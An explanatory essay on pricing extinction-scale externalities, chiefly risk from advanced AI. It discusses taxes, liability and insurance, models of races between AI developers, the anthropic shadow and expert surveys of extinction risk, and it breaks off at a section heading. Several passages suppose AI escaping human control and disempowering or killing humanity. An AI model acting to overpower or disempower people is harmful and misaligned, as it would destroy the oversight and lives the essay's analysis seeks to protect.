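# The economics of extinction-scale externalities: why a catastrophe seen only when it happens is hard to price

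## Externalities, and what it takes to put a price on harm

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it, and who are neither paid for the cost nor charged for the benefit. The textbook example is factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. The factory owner pays for coal, wages and rent but not for the dirty washing, so he makes more smoke than he would if he had to pay for the damage. Economists have worked for about a century on ways to make him bear that cost, mainly taxes, private bargains, lawsuits and insurance.

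An activity with a small chance of killing everyone also has an externality in this sense, on the largest possible scale. But the usual remedies depend on things that the disaster would remove. Much of the recent writing on the problem is about advanced AI. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list catastrophic risk among AI's externalities, alongside lost jobs and higher electricity prices near data centres. Developers keep the gains from building more powerful systems, while the risk falls on everybody, including future generations. Faivre and Cen also call the probability and the expected harm "inherently speculative", which makes it hard to set a price. The difficulty is easier to see after looking at the factory, where the remedies mostly work.

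### Four ways to make a factory count its smoke

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, listed the costs of town smoke: damage to buildings and vegetables, washing clothes, cleaning rooms, and extra lighting. He called it a "heavy uncharged loss on the community" and proposed a tax to remedy such losses. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives the rule economists now teach, which is to charge the polluter a tax equal to the harm done to others, known as a Pigouvian tax.

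Suppose a furnace earns its owner $50,000 a year, its smoke does $80,000 of damage to the street, and a filter that stops the smoke costs $30,000 a year. Without a tax, the owner skips the filter, and the town, including the owner, is $30,000 a year worse off than if the furnace did not exist. If the smoke is taxed at $80,000 a year, the owner buys the filter, pays no tax and keeps $20,000. The officials who set the tax don't need to know that filters exist. If the filter cost $60,000 instead, the owner would shut the furnace down, which would also be the right outcome because the furnace earns less than the cost of either the filter or the smoke damage.

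Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected to this framing. He argued that stopping the smoke harms the factory just as the smoke harms the neighbours, so the question is which harm to avoid. In his example, a cattle-raiser with two steers works next to a farmer, and a third steer would trample another $3 of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to stop at two, and he gives up that money by keeping the third. Either way the animal costs him $3, and he keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more. The law therefore affects who ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

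The same applies to the furnace. Neighbours with no legal right to clean air could offer to pay for the filter, and any sum between $30,000 and $80,000 would leave both sides better off. But this assumes that bargaining is free, and Coase was clear that it isn't. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When smoke reaches a vast number of people, arranging the deal can easily cost more than the deal would gain. Helbling adds that the parties need well-defined property rights and that each must know what the other knows.

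Smoke is a certain harm, but many of the harms that courts and insurers deal with are accidents. Suppose the factory also has a boiler with a one-in-100 chance each year of bursting and doing $10 million of damage. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, which is $100,000 a year. A better valve would cost $20,000 a year and cut the chance to one in 1,000, reducing the expected harm to $10,000 a year.

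Under strict liability the owner pays for whatever damage the boiler does, careless or not. Without the valve he faces an average bill of $100,000 a year. With it he faces $10,000 plus the $20,000 for the valve, so he buys it. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes the general version. An injurer who spends x on care has a probability p(x) of causing harm h, and under strict liability he picks x to minimise

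x + p(x)h

which is also the total that society would like to minimise. A purely selfish owner therefore takes the right amount of care.

An insured owner no longer pays the damages, so the incentive to buy the valve depends on whether the insurer can see it. An insurer that inspects the boiler can charge $100,000 without the valve and $10,000 with it (ignoring the insurer's own costs), and the owner again spends $20,000 to save $90,000. If the insurer cannot see the valve, the premium is the same either way, and an owner with full cover has no financial reason to buy one. Shavell shows that owners in that position will generally take out only partial cover, so they still bear part of the loss and keep some incentive to buy the valve.

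### What the remedies depend on

All of this depends on somebody being able to measure the harm. The tax office has to know the $80,000 figure before it can set the tax, and a court has to know the $10 million figure before it can award damages. Laundry bills are fairly easy to measure, while deaths are harder to value, though courts and regulators routinely put figures on them.

Where the harm is uncertain, somebody also has to estimate its probability, and who does so depends on the remedy. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, uses the example of oil tankers. The danger of a spill depends on the strength of the hull, the training of the crew and the amount of fishing and tourism along the coast. A tax official cannot track all of that, so the tax in his model falls on the amount of oil carried. A sound tanker then pays too much and a rotten one too little, and neither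 pays less for hiring a pilot boat. Liability avoids this problem because the state has to work out only the damage from a spill that has happened, not the chance of one. Shipowners still need some idea of the odds to decide how careful to be, but they know their ships better than a tax official does.

Shavell thinks this advantage makes liability the better tool for most accidents. He thinks taxes are better suited to air pollution, where one tonne does much the same harm as another and victims struggle to prove whose tonne hurt them. A court can ignore the probability of harm because it examines the damage afterwards, so liability has this advantage only if a court survives the accident.

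The payer must also have enough money. A factory owner with $1 million cannot lose more than that, however much his boiler destroys, a condition lawyers call being judgment-proof. He might still manage a $100,000 annual tax, which is why Shavell notes that limited assets weaken a tax less than they weaken liability. Some injurers also escape suit because the harm is hard to trace or too small to be worth a lawsuit. If victims sue only half the time, the owner takes only half the harm into account. In Shavell's model, the best policy is to make injurers who are sued pay in full and to tax the part of the expected harm that lawsuits miss. Shavell's earlier paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists inability to pay and escape from suit among four considerations that determine the choice between liability and direct safety rules. The other two are administrative cost and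 whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the danger.

Finally, somebody has to be alive to receive the payment. This seems obvious, and the economics of accidents rarely mentions it. Ordinary deaths don't cause the problem, since the family of a neighbour killed by the boiler can sue. The money doesn't have to go to the victims, either. Shavell points out that if injurers paid the state for the harm and victims bore their own losses, both would have the right incentives. So all that's needed is a person or institution able to collect when the payment falls due. A tax on risk falls due before any accident, while damages and insurance payouts fall due afterwards.

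Human extinction fails even this low test for any payment due afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build AI that matches the full range of human abilities, rejects liability for the event itself because "there will be no one alive to pay out". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls existential risks "obviously" uninsurable on the commercial market, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says no institution can insure them.

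### Extinction and survivable catastrophe

Extinction risk here means the probability that an activity kills everyone, leaving nobody to claim compensation, pay it or learn from the mistake. After a survivable catastrophe, however large, people, courts and markets still exist. Congress drew a similar distinction in the U.S. Code in 2022. It defines an "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale.

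The difference is one of kind, and a formula in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, shows where it enters. Economists often write the welfare of a society over time as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from it, ρ is the rate at which we discount the future, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The unusual term is S_t, which equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A depression or a war lowers consumption for some years before it recovers, but S_t stays at 1. Extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, which makes every later term in the sum zero.

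The people who would have lived in those later years pose a further difficulty for anyone who thinks their lives count. Coase's farmer could make his neighbour an offer, but these people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, as the Australian Treasury lecture observes.

The boundary is less clear than the two definitions suggest. The lecture would also group a collapse from which humanity could never recover with extinction. Questions about payment, though, depend on whether the institutions survive. A war that left a few thousand people and no courts would not be extinction under the American definition, but it would end damages claims just as completely.

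### A one-in-a-million project

Consider a firm worth $1 trillion. It plans a project that will earn $10 billion and that carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Suppose that the $10 billion is the whole benefit. (Customers might gain more than the firm earns, which would make the case for the project stronger.)

To weigh the deaths against the money, we can value each life at $10 million. This is roughly the value of a statistical life in the United States, which is the amount people pay to reduce a small risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. Eight billion lives are then worth $80 quadrillion, or 80,000 times the value of the firm. Multiplying by the one-in-a-million probability gives an expected harm of $80 billion. This exceeds the project's $10 billion gain, so the project should not go ahead.

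The $80 quadrillion is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year, and no one could ever pay it. The $80 billion is easier to believe. At $10 million a life, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10 to the person who bears it. The project puts that risk on 8 billion people, so the total is $80 billion.

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured a one-in-a-million chance of extinction for any real project, and an American value of life is high for the whole world, because it reflects what people can afford to pay for safety and most people have much less to spend than Americans do. The verdict does not depend on the exact number, however. The project breaks even only if the average person would pay no more than $1.25 to remove the risk, or $1.25 million a life. It would also break even at the original $10 million a life if the chance of disaster were one in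 8 million, and nobody knows how to tell that from one in a million.

Suppose the same firm has a different project, also worth $10 billion, with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing one million people. This disaster is a hundred times more likely than the first but would kill far fewer people. The loss would be $10 trillion and the expected harm $1 billion.

| | Extinction project | Survivable project |
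|---|---|---|
| Gain to the firm | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Chance of disaster | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 8 billion | 1 million |
| Loss if it happens | $80 quadrillion | $10 trillion |
| Expected harm | $80 billion | $1 billion |

On this arithmetic the survivable project should go ahead, though the calculation doesn't account for whether the million people agreed to it. A charge for the risk would still be useful. A firm that had to pay the $1 billion of expected harm would spend $300 million on a safeguard that halved the danger, because that would cut the charge by $500 million. If the catastrophe happened, more than 7.9 billion people would survive and could hold an inquiry, sue the firm and collect what they could of its $1 trillion, which would cover a tenth of the loss.

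## Why people who would die too still take the risk

One objection to calling extinction an externality is that the people who cause it would die too. Unlike a factory owner who can move upwind of his own smoke, a developer can't escape an AI that kills everyone. Matthew Barnett made this objection in a June 2024 comment on Barnes's *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a guide for philanthropists which argues that AI companies take the profits while society bears the harm. Barnett doubted that rational, fully informed developers would race towards an existential risk that they bear too. He thought the main problem was ignorance, because it is hard to predict what AI will do over the decades after it spreads. A tax makes sense if developers pass a known danger on to others, but research might do more good if nobody knows the danger.

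### What the insiders stand to lose

In the one-in-a-million project, the developers' own risk of death barely changes their calculation. Suppose that 10,000 insiders (owners, managers and engineers) make the decision and share the $10 billion gain, an average of $1 million each. Each would pay $10 to avoid the risk, so it costs the whole group $100,000, compared with $80 billion for everyone on Earth.

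Insiders also have families and friends. If each cared about 100 other people as much as about himself, the group would count an expected loss of about $10 million, which is still only a thousandth of the gain.

At $10 million each, the insiders' own lives are worth $100 billion, so they break even on the project at a one-in-ten chance of extinction. They would probably refuse at a lower risk, because the $10 million figure comes from choices about small risks, and few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of death for $1 million. If they wanted ten times as much for the same risk, they would stop at one in 100. At $10 million per life, humanity as a whole breaks even at one in 8 million.

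Barnett is right about a project that its developers think is quite likely to kill them. But selfish, well-informed developers would accept a wide range of smaller risks that everyone else would refuse. Ignorance makes this worse. A developer who can't tell a risk of one in 1,000 from one in a million has no selfish reason to find out, since he would go ahead either way.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, applies the same reasoning to people who do care about humanity. In one example, a man can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. He believes AI lawyers are gradually taking power away from people, and this bothers him, but hiring one himself adds so little to the problem that he does it and saves $9,900. In another, a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that her model is the one that threatens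 humanity. If cancelling it would end her career, she will do so only if she values humanity's future about a hundred times as much as that career. Going ahead is easier still if the disaster is decades away, because she can enjoy the rewards in the meantime.

### Why governments don't make up the difference

A government answers to far more people than a firm does, so it has more reason to stop such projects or pay for the missing safety. Yet in the Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh gives five reasons why societies spend too little on their own survival. The first is that the unborn have no say in the decision.

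His second reason is free-riding between countries. Survival is a global public good, so a country that pays for it cannot keep the benefit to itself. If the United States government counted all of its roughly 340 million people, it would put their expected loss from the one-in-a-million project at $3.4 billion. It would still approve the project if the $10 billion stayed in the country. It would also refuse to spend $5 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the world would gain $80 billion. China and India have about 1.4 billion people each, so at the same $10 a person either could justify the expense, but each would rather the other paid.

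Leigh also argues that markets reward innovation in dangerous capability, which raises the risk of extinction, much more than innovation in defensive capacity, which lowers it. A company can sell a more powerful model, but if it discovers how to keep such models under control, it also helps its rivals and future generations and can't charge them for the help. Some safety work is profitable because customers want products that work as intended. But customers pay mostly to avoid failures they would notice themselves, and they wouldn't notice a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

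The fourth reason is uncertainty, which resembles Barnett's point about ignorance. About one house in 300 catches fire each year, so a city can work out how many firefighters to hire. No such record exists for extinction. Leigh worries that policymakers' estimates may be too low, but he gives no evidence that they are too low rather than too high. His better argument is that nobody could learn from an extinction and try again, which is a reason to lean towards caution.

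The last reason is politics. Voters see news coverage of a government responding to a crisis, but they don't see the catastrophes it prevents. They also have little reason to study remote dangers, because a single vote has almost no effect.

Leigh doesn't estimate how much each reason contributes, but his example of COVID gives some idea. After SARS, Ebola and several other warnings, many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020. Free-riding and unborn people's lack of a say can't explain much of that, because a stockpile of masks mainly protects the living citizens of the country that buys it. Politics and uncertainty seem to be enough to cause serious neglect even when a country would keep most of the benefit of preparing.

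### A race in which the size of the disaster drops out

So far the insiders have accepted a small risk for a large reward, but competition can push them into a gamble they expect to lose. AI Impacts describes a simple version, in which a person who believes others will take the risk anyway sees little harm in taking it too. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, develops a formal version in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026).

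Two players are racing to deploy an AI that matches the full range of human abilities. Tan has the United States and China in mind. Whoever deploys first is the leader and pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − π the system is unsafe and both players suffer ruin, which costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

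Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player would rather lead than follow when the leader's payoff is higher. The ruin term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when we set them equal:

(1 − 2S)πV = I, which gives V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Above that value of V, each player wants to deploy first. The formula does not contain D, so making the disaster worse does not change the decision.

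Suppose the investment is 100, the chance of success is one half, the follower gets nothing, and ruin costs each player 1,000. Each player then wants to go first if the prize exceeds 200. With a prize of 600, the leader expects to gain 300 from success, lose 500 to ruin and spend 100 on the investment, for a total of −300. The follower expects −500. Both would be better off if the technology didn't exist, but each tries to get there first because −300 is better than −500. If ruin costs 10,000 instead, the payoffs are −4,800 and −5,000, and leading is still better by 200.

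Judged on its own, the leader's gamble pays only if the prize covers both the investment and the expected ruin:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

With the original numbers, this is 1,200. Tan calls the range of prizes between 200 and 1,200 the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose. The region grows with the size of the disaster. If ruin is set at 10,000, it runs from 200 to 10,200. With the original numbers, a planner who cared about both players would count the ruin twice and wait for a prize of 2,200. Even that figure is too low for a race between two firms, because it leaves out the harm to everyone who works for neither.

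The main derivation is correct, but the paper contains two slips. The printed condition for the suicide region to exist includes the prize V, which should not be there, because the region lies between two thresholds that don't depend on the actual prize. The correct condition, for S below one half, is

D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

When the follower gets nothing, any positive cost of ruin is enough. Tan also reverses the two thresholds in his formula for the region's width, which would make the region shrink as D grows. Neither error changes his conclusions.

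Although the size of the disaster cancels, its probability still matters because π, the chance of success, remains in the formula. If π falls from one half to one in ten, the players hold off until the prize reaches 1,000 instead of 200. This weakens Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that frightens everyone, would do little to slow the race. He reasons that a warning shot raises people's estimate of D, which has no effect. But it would probably also lower their estimate of π, which would make them wait longer.

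A player's opinion of the rival also matters. Suppose each player gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and the rival's only 40%. Following now looks worse by 100 (a tenth of D, the cost of ruin), which offsets the whole investment, so the player wants to lead however small the prize. A larger D now gives the player more reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra motive a "saviour premium" and sees it in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run rival AI companies. Two rivals can both race because each believes its own system is safer, even though at most one of them can be right.

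Tan proposes making developers post money before they deploy, and sharing the prize, for example through a "windfall clause", an agreement to redistribute the profits from advanced AI. Developers have less reason to fear falling behind if the follower also gains. In the numerical example, giving the follower about 45% of the prize raises the racing threshold to the planner's 2,200, and an equal split removes the reason to race. But the right share depends on D and π, which nobody knows. Sharing also works only if the winner keeps the agreement after gaining what Tan describes as dominance over everyone else.

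### Would the rival really go ahead?

The cancellation depends on what the rival does when a player holds back. In Tan's model, the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. If the rival held back too, waiting would be worth zero, which is better than −300. Both players would then wait until the prize reached 1,200, and they would wait longer if the disaster were worse.

The decision also changes if the rival slows down. Suppose that, without pressure, the rival would spend more time on safety and deploy at a 90% chance of success. The player who waits then faces an expected loss of 100, compared with 300 for deploying first. Tan himself assumes that the chance of success rises with time spent on research, so if dropping out of the race gives the rival time to be careful, the size of the disaster again affects the player's choice.

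Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study the choice before the race begins. Two countries each decide whether to develop AI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. One is certain to succeed first and gets A, while the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with a lower probability, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the danger.

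When the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but brings the danger into being. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a country that holds back against an accelerating rival has a 30% chance of winning. Accelerating then adds 16 to its expected prize. The table shows one country's payoff when the danger causes a loss of 10 and when it causes a loss of 30.

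| | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, rival holds back | 66 | 46 |
| It holds back, rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the danger lowers a country's payoff by 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate and get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. When the danger lowers the payoff by 30, a country that expects restraint does best to hold back too. But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 16 in both columns, because the country bears the same loss from the danger either way. This cancellation, which Tan also found, means a race can persist even when the danger is large.

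Tan replies that his model describes a race already in progress, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. The two results are consistent, and the disagreement is about which situation we are in. Abraham and colleagues also make restraint look safer than it may be, since in their model a country that develops at the normal pace creates no catastrophic risk. They conclude that countries need ways to check on each other, because each will accelerate if it believes its rival is accelerating. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise call the race a trust dilemma.

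The models discussed so far treat the two sides as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) in which one country is ahead and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. Both countries pause if they think the catastrophe would be bad enough. If they think it would be less bad, the leading country may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the one behind races because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level.

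Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that even firms that care only about profit can restrain themselves. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels they may race or keep pace with safety research, and at high levels only restraint is stable. The size of the risk matters because a leader who pauses makes both firms safer, at least until the other catches up. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

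Fudenberg and Koh note that Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported him. These statements are weak evidence against the assumption that a rival will go ahead whatever happens, because a company can call for a slowdown in public and carry on in private.

Even where restraint is stable, the players count only their own losses. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an online essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple model in which neither side builds anything if both keep to a pact. Cheating is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is now the cheat's own loss in a disaster. For the firm with 10,000 insiders, W is $10 billion and D is $100 billion, so the threshold is about 9%. Two such firms could keep a pact not to run a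 project with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. If the chance were one in a million, each would break the pact, and would have gone ahead even without a rival.

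## Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened

The one-in-a-million chance of disaster in the example project was an assumption. At one in 8 million, the project would break even. Anyone who wants to tax, insure or regulate such a project needs a way to tell these two risks apart.

For ordinary hazards, the way to do it is to count. If one house in 300 catches fire each year, an insurer with 300,000 houses expects 1,000 fires, and luck will rarely move the total by more than about 60. A single year of claims therefore pins the rate down to within about 6%. The claims also show what a fire costs. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, write a simple version of the insurer's model as

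X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of losses up to time t and each Z is the size of one loss. The expected total is the expected number of losses multiplied by their average size, and past claims supply both.

Drug regulators learn in a similar way. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, so the regulator mainly needs to find out how often a new drug causes it. Trials give a first estimate, which improves as patients take the drug after approval. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the shared definitions, tests and reporting systems needed to count such harms.

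For human extinction the count is zero, and it will still be zero whenever anyone checks.

### What a clean record can prove

A record of zero disasters is still worth something. If an activity has a probability p of disaster each time, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% standard, we can reject any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

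because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. Regulators require this calculation for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

By the same rule, ruling out a one-in-a-million risk takes about three million trials without a catastrophe. At one trial a day, that would take more than 8,000 years. Showing that the example project's risk was below its break-even point of one in 8 million would take 24 million such trials.

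The rule of three gives only an upper limit on the risk. A hundred trials without a disaster leave room for a 3% risk even if the true risk is zero. A single best estimate requires an assumption about what was likely before the trials began. Laplace treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an estimate of 1/(n + 2) after n trials without a disaster, or about 1% after 100. Someone who started out thinking disaster almost impossible would get a much lower estimate from the same record.

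The trials also have to be independent and alike, and releases of AI models are neither. Developers build each model on the last and make it more capable, so a thousand harmless releases are weak evidence about the first model that could overpower us. It also takes time to know that a trial was harmless. An AI model that first did damage after five years of use would be counted as harmless until then. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who find no harms to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients took part and for how long.

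*Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years, which by the rule of three puts the risk of extinction from natural causes below about 1.5 in 100,000 a year. That is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, but the record includes no years with AI that greatly exceeds human abilities.

### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers doubt that even 200,000 years of survival should reassure us, because we could only observe a history in which we survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, raised this problem after physicists had studied whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, applied it to asteroids and supervolcanoes, and argued that the historical record makes deadly events look rarer than they are. They wrote that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability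 estimates" for events certain to kill everyone.

In one example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in some period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Suppose we don't know whether our planet is volatile, with that 50% chance, or calm, with a 1% chance. We can picture 1,000 equally likely histories for each kind of planet.

| | Volatile planet | Calm planet |
|---|---|---|
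| No eruption | 500 | 990 |
| Eruption, life survives | 50 | 1 |
| Eruption, life ends | 450 | 9 |

On the volatile planet, 550 histories end with survivors, and 50 of those include an eruption. Survivors therefore see an eruption in one history out of 11, although the real chance is one in two, 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues report this factor, and their arithmetic is correct.

An inhabitant who finds no eruption in her planet's past can judge which kind of planet she is on by comparing the number of histories without eruptions. There are 500 for the volatile planet and 990 for the calm one, so the odds are about two to one that hers is calm. If she considered only the bias, her clean record would barely help, since 91% of survivors on the volatile planet would see one too. But the volatile planet also leaves far fewer survivors, 550 against 991. The counts of clean histories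 would be the same if eruptions never killed anyone, so the deadliness of eruptions should not affect her conclusion.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that for models of this kind in general, long survival is evidence that the danger is low, and this cancels the bias in what survivors see. He also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's volcanoes but whose life never depended on them. She would treat our survival as evidence, and he argues that we should too, because we know everything relevant that she knows.

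The main question is whether your survival can be evidence when you could never have observed the alternative. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), an online essay, tests this with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and live. If survival were no evidence of which gun you had, you wouldn't mind switching guns for a second round. But players who switch have about a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about one in two for players who keep the same gun.

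The shadow returns under special assumptions. Suppose the universe has a vast number of inhabited planets that share the same unknown rate of eruptions, and you regard yourself as a random draw from only those observers who have reached our stage of history. Somebody always reaches that stage, so the fact that you have reached it is no evidence of safety. The essay describes this choice of comparison group as arbitrary. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers still disagree about how to reason in such cases, but his argument seems right for ordinary hazards.

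Correcting for the bias can make little practical difference. Tegmark and Bostrom used a method designed to avoid it and concluded that cosmic catastrophes strike less than once in 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas calculated that ignoring the bias changes that figure to 4.5 billion years. The dispute matters even less for AI, because there is hardly any record for the bias to distort.

### When nobody knows what could go wrong

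The probability of a house fire is known. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished such cases from those where we can describe an event but can't say how likely it is, which is now called Knightian uncertainty. An AI helping terrorists make a biological weapon is an example of this uncertainty. Carpenter and colleagues argue that advanced AI involves a third condition, in which nobody has thought of some of the possible disasters.

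One classification divides catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that have happened. Most disasters can move through all three groups as people think harder and gain experience. Human extinction can't enter the third group while anyone is alive to record it.

An estimate that adds up the probabilities of the known routes to disaster will be too low if the list is incomplete, even if the figure for each route is right. One way to avoid this is to ask people directly for the probability of extinction, without listing the routes, but they then have very little to calculate from.

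### What AI researchers say

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. One group estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The median was also 5% in a second group, which was asked about the same outcome within 100 years. A third group considered only disasters caused by our inability to control AI, and its median was 10%.

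These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Different people answered each version, but every group had more than 600 members and the 2022 survey found the same gap between 5% and 10%, so the wording is a more likely explanation than chance. All three questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, which would leave people alive.

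The survey measures researchers' stated estimates. About 15% of those invited took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported. Katja Grace replies to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. These findings are good evidence that the result didn't come from worried researchers volunteering in large numbers, though the last one also casts doubt on how much knowledge the figure reflects.

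Grace and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses, citing an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower numbers after seeing example odds for other unlikely events. Dividing 5% by a million gives one in 20 million, which would reduce the example project's expected harm from $4 quadrillion to $4 billion, and the project would go ahead. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to probabilities than most graduates, but it is a serious problem for proposals to set fees from expert surveys.

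We can check only the survey's predictions about things other than extinction, such as when AI will be able to do particular tasks. A researcher could get all of those right and still be wrong about extinction.

### Forecasters with a track record

Forecasting tournaments also include people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate, known as superforecasters. The largest tournament on existential risk ran in 2022 with 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on specific risks. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%.

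The organisers also included short-term questions so that they could score the participants. By mid-2025 they knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well, so the scores give little reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower figure. By the rule of three, we would have to survive about 100 independent chances of extinction to reject an estimate of 3%.

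The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to see if they could change each other's minds. One group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. They looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together, but neither group moved much. The 0.12% group can regard a few more years without a catastrophe as confirmation, but the 20% group expected none in those years anyway.

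The newest forecasts date from May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate figures for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the first world and 10% in the second. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, a threshold at which most people would survive.

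| Who answered | Event caused by AI | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | Death of over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | Death of over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

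Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. In the 2026 forecasts, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and a one-in-four chance that the event, if it does happen, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

A different panel was much more pessimistic. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current trends continue. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%.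 The two panels were asked about different events, but their estimates are compatible only if most of the 18 risks overlap, or if democracy is in much more danger than lives and money. By 2031 we should have some idea which panel was closer, but only for survivable catastrophes.

### Building the estimate from parts

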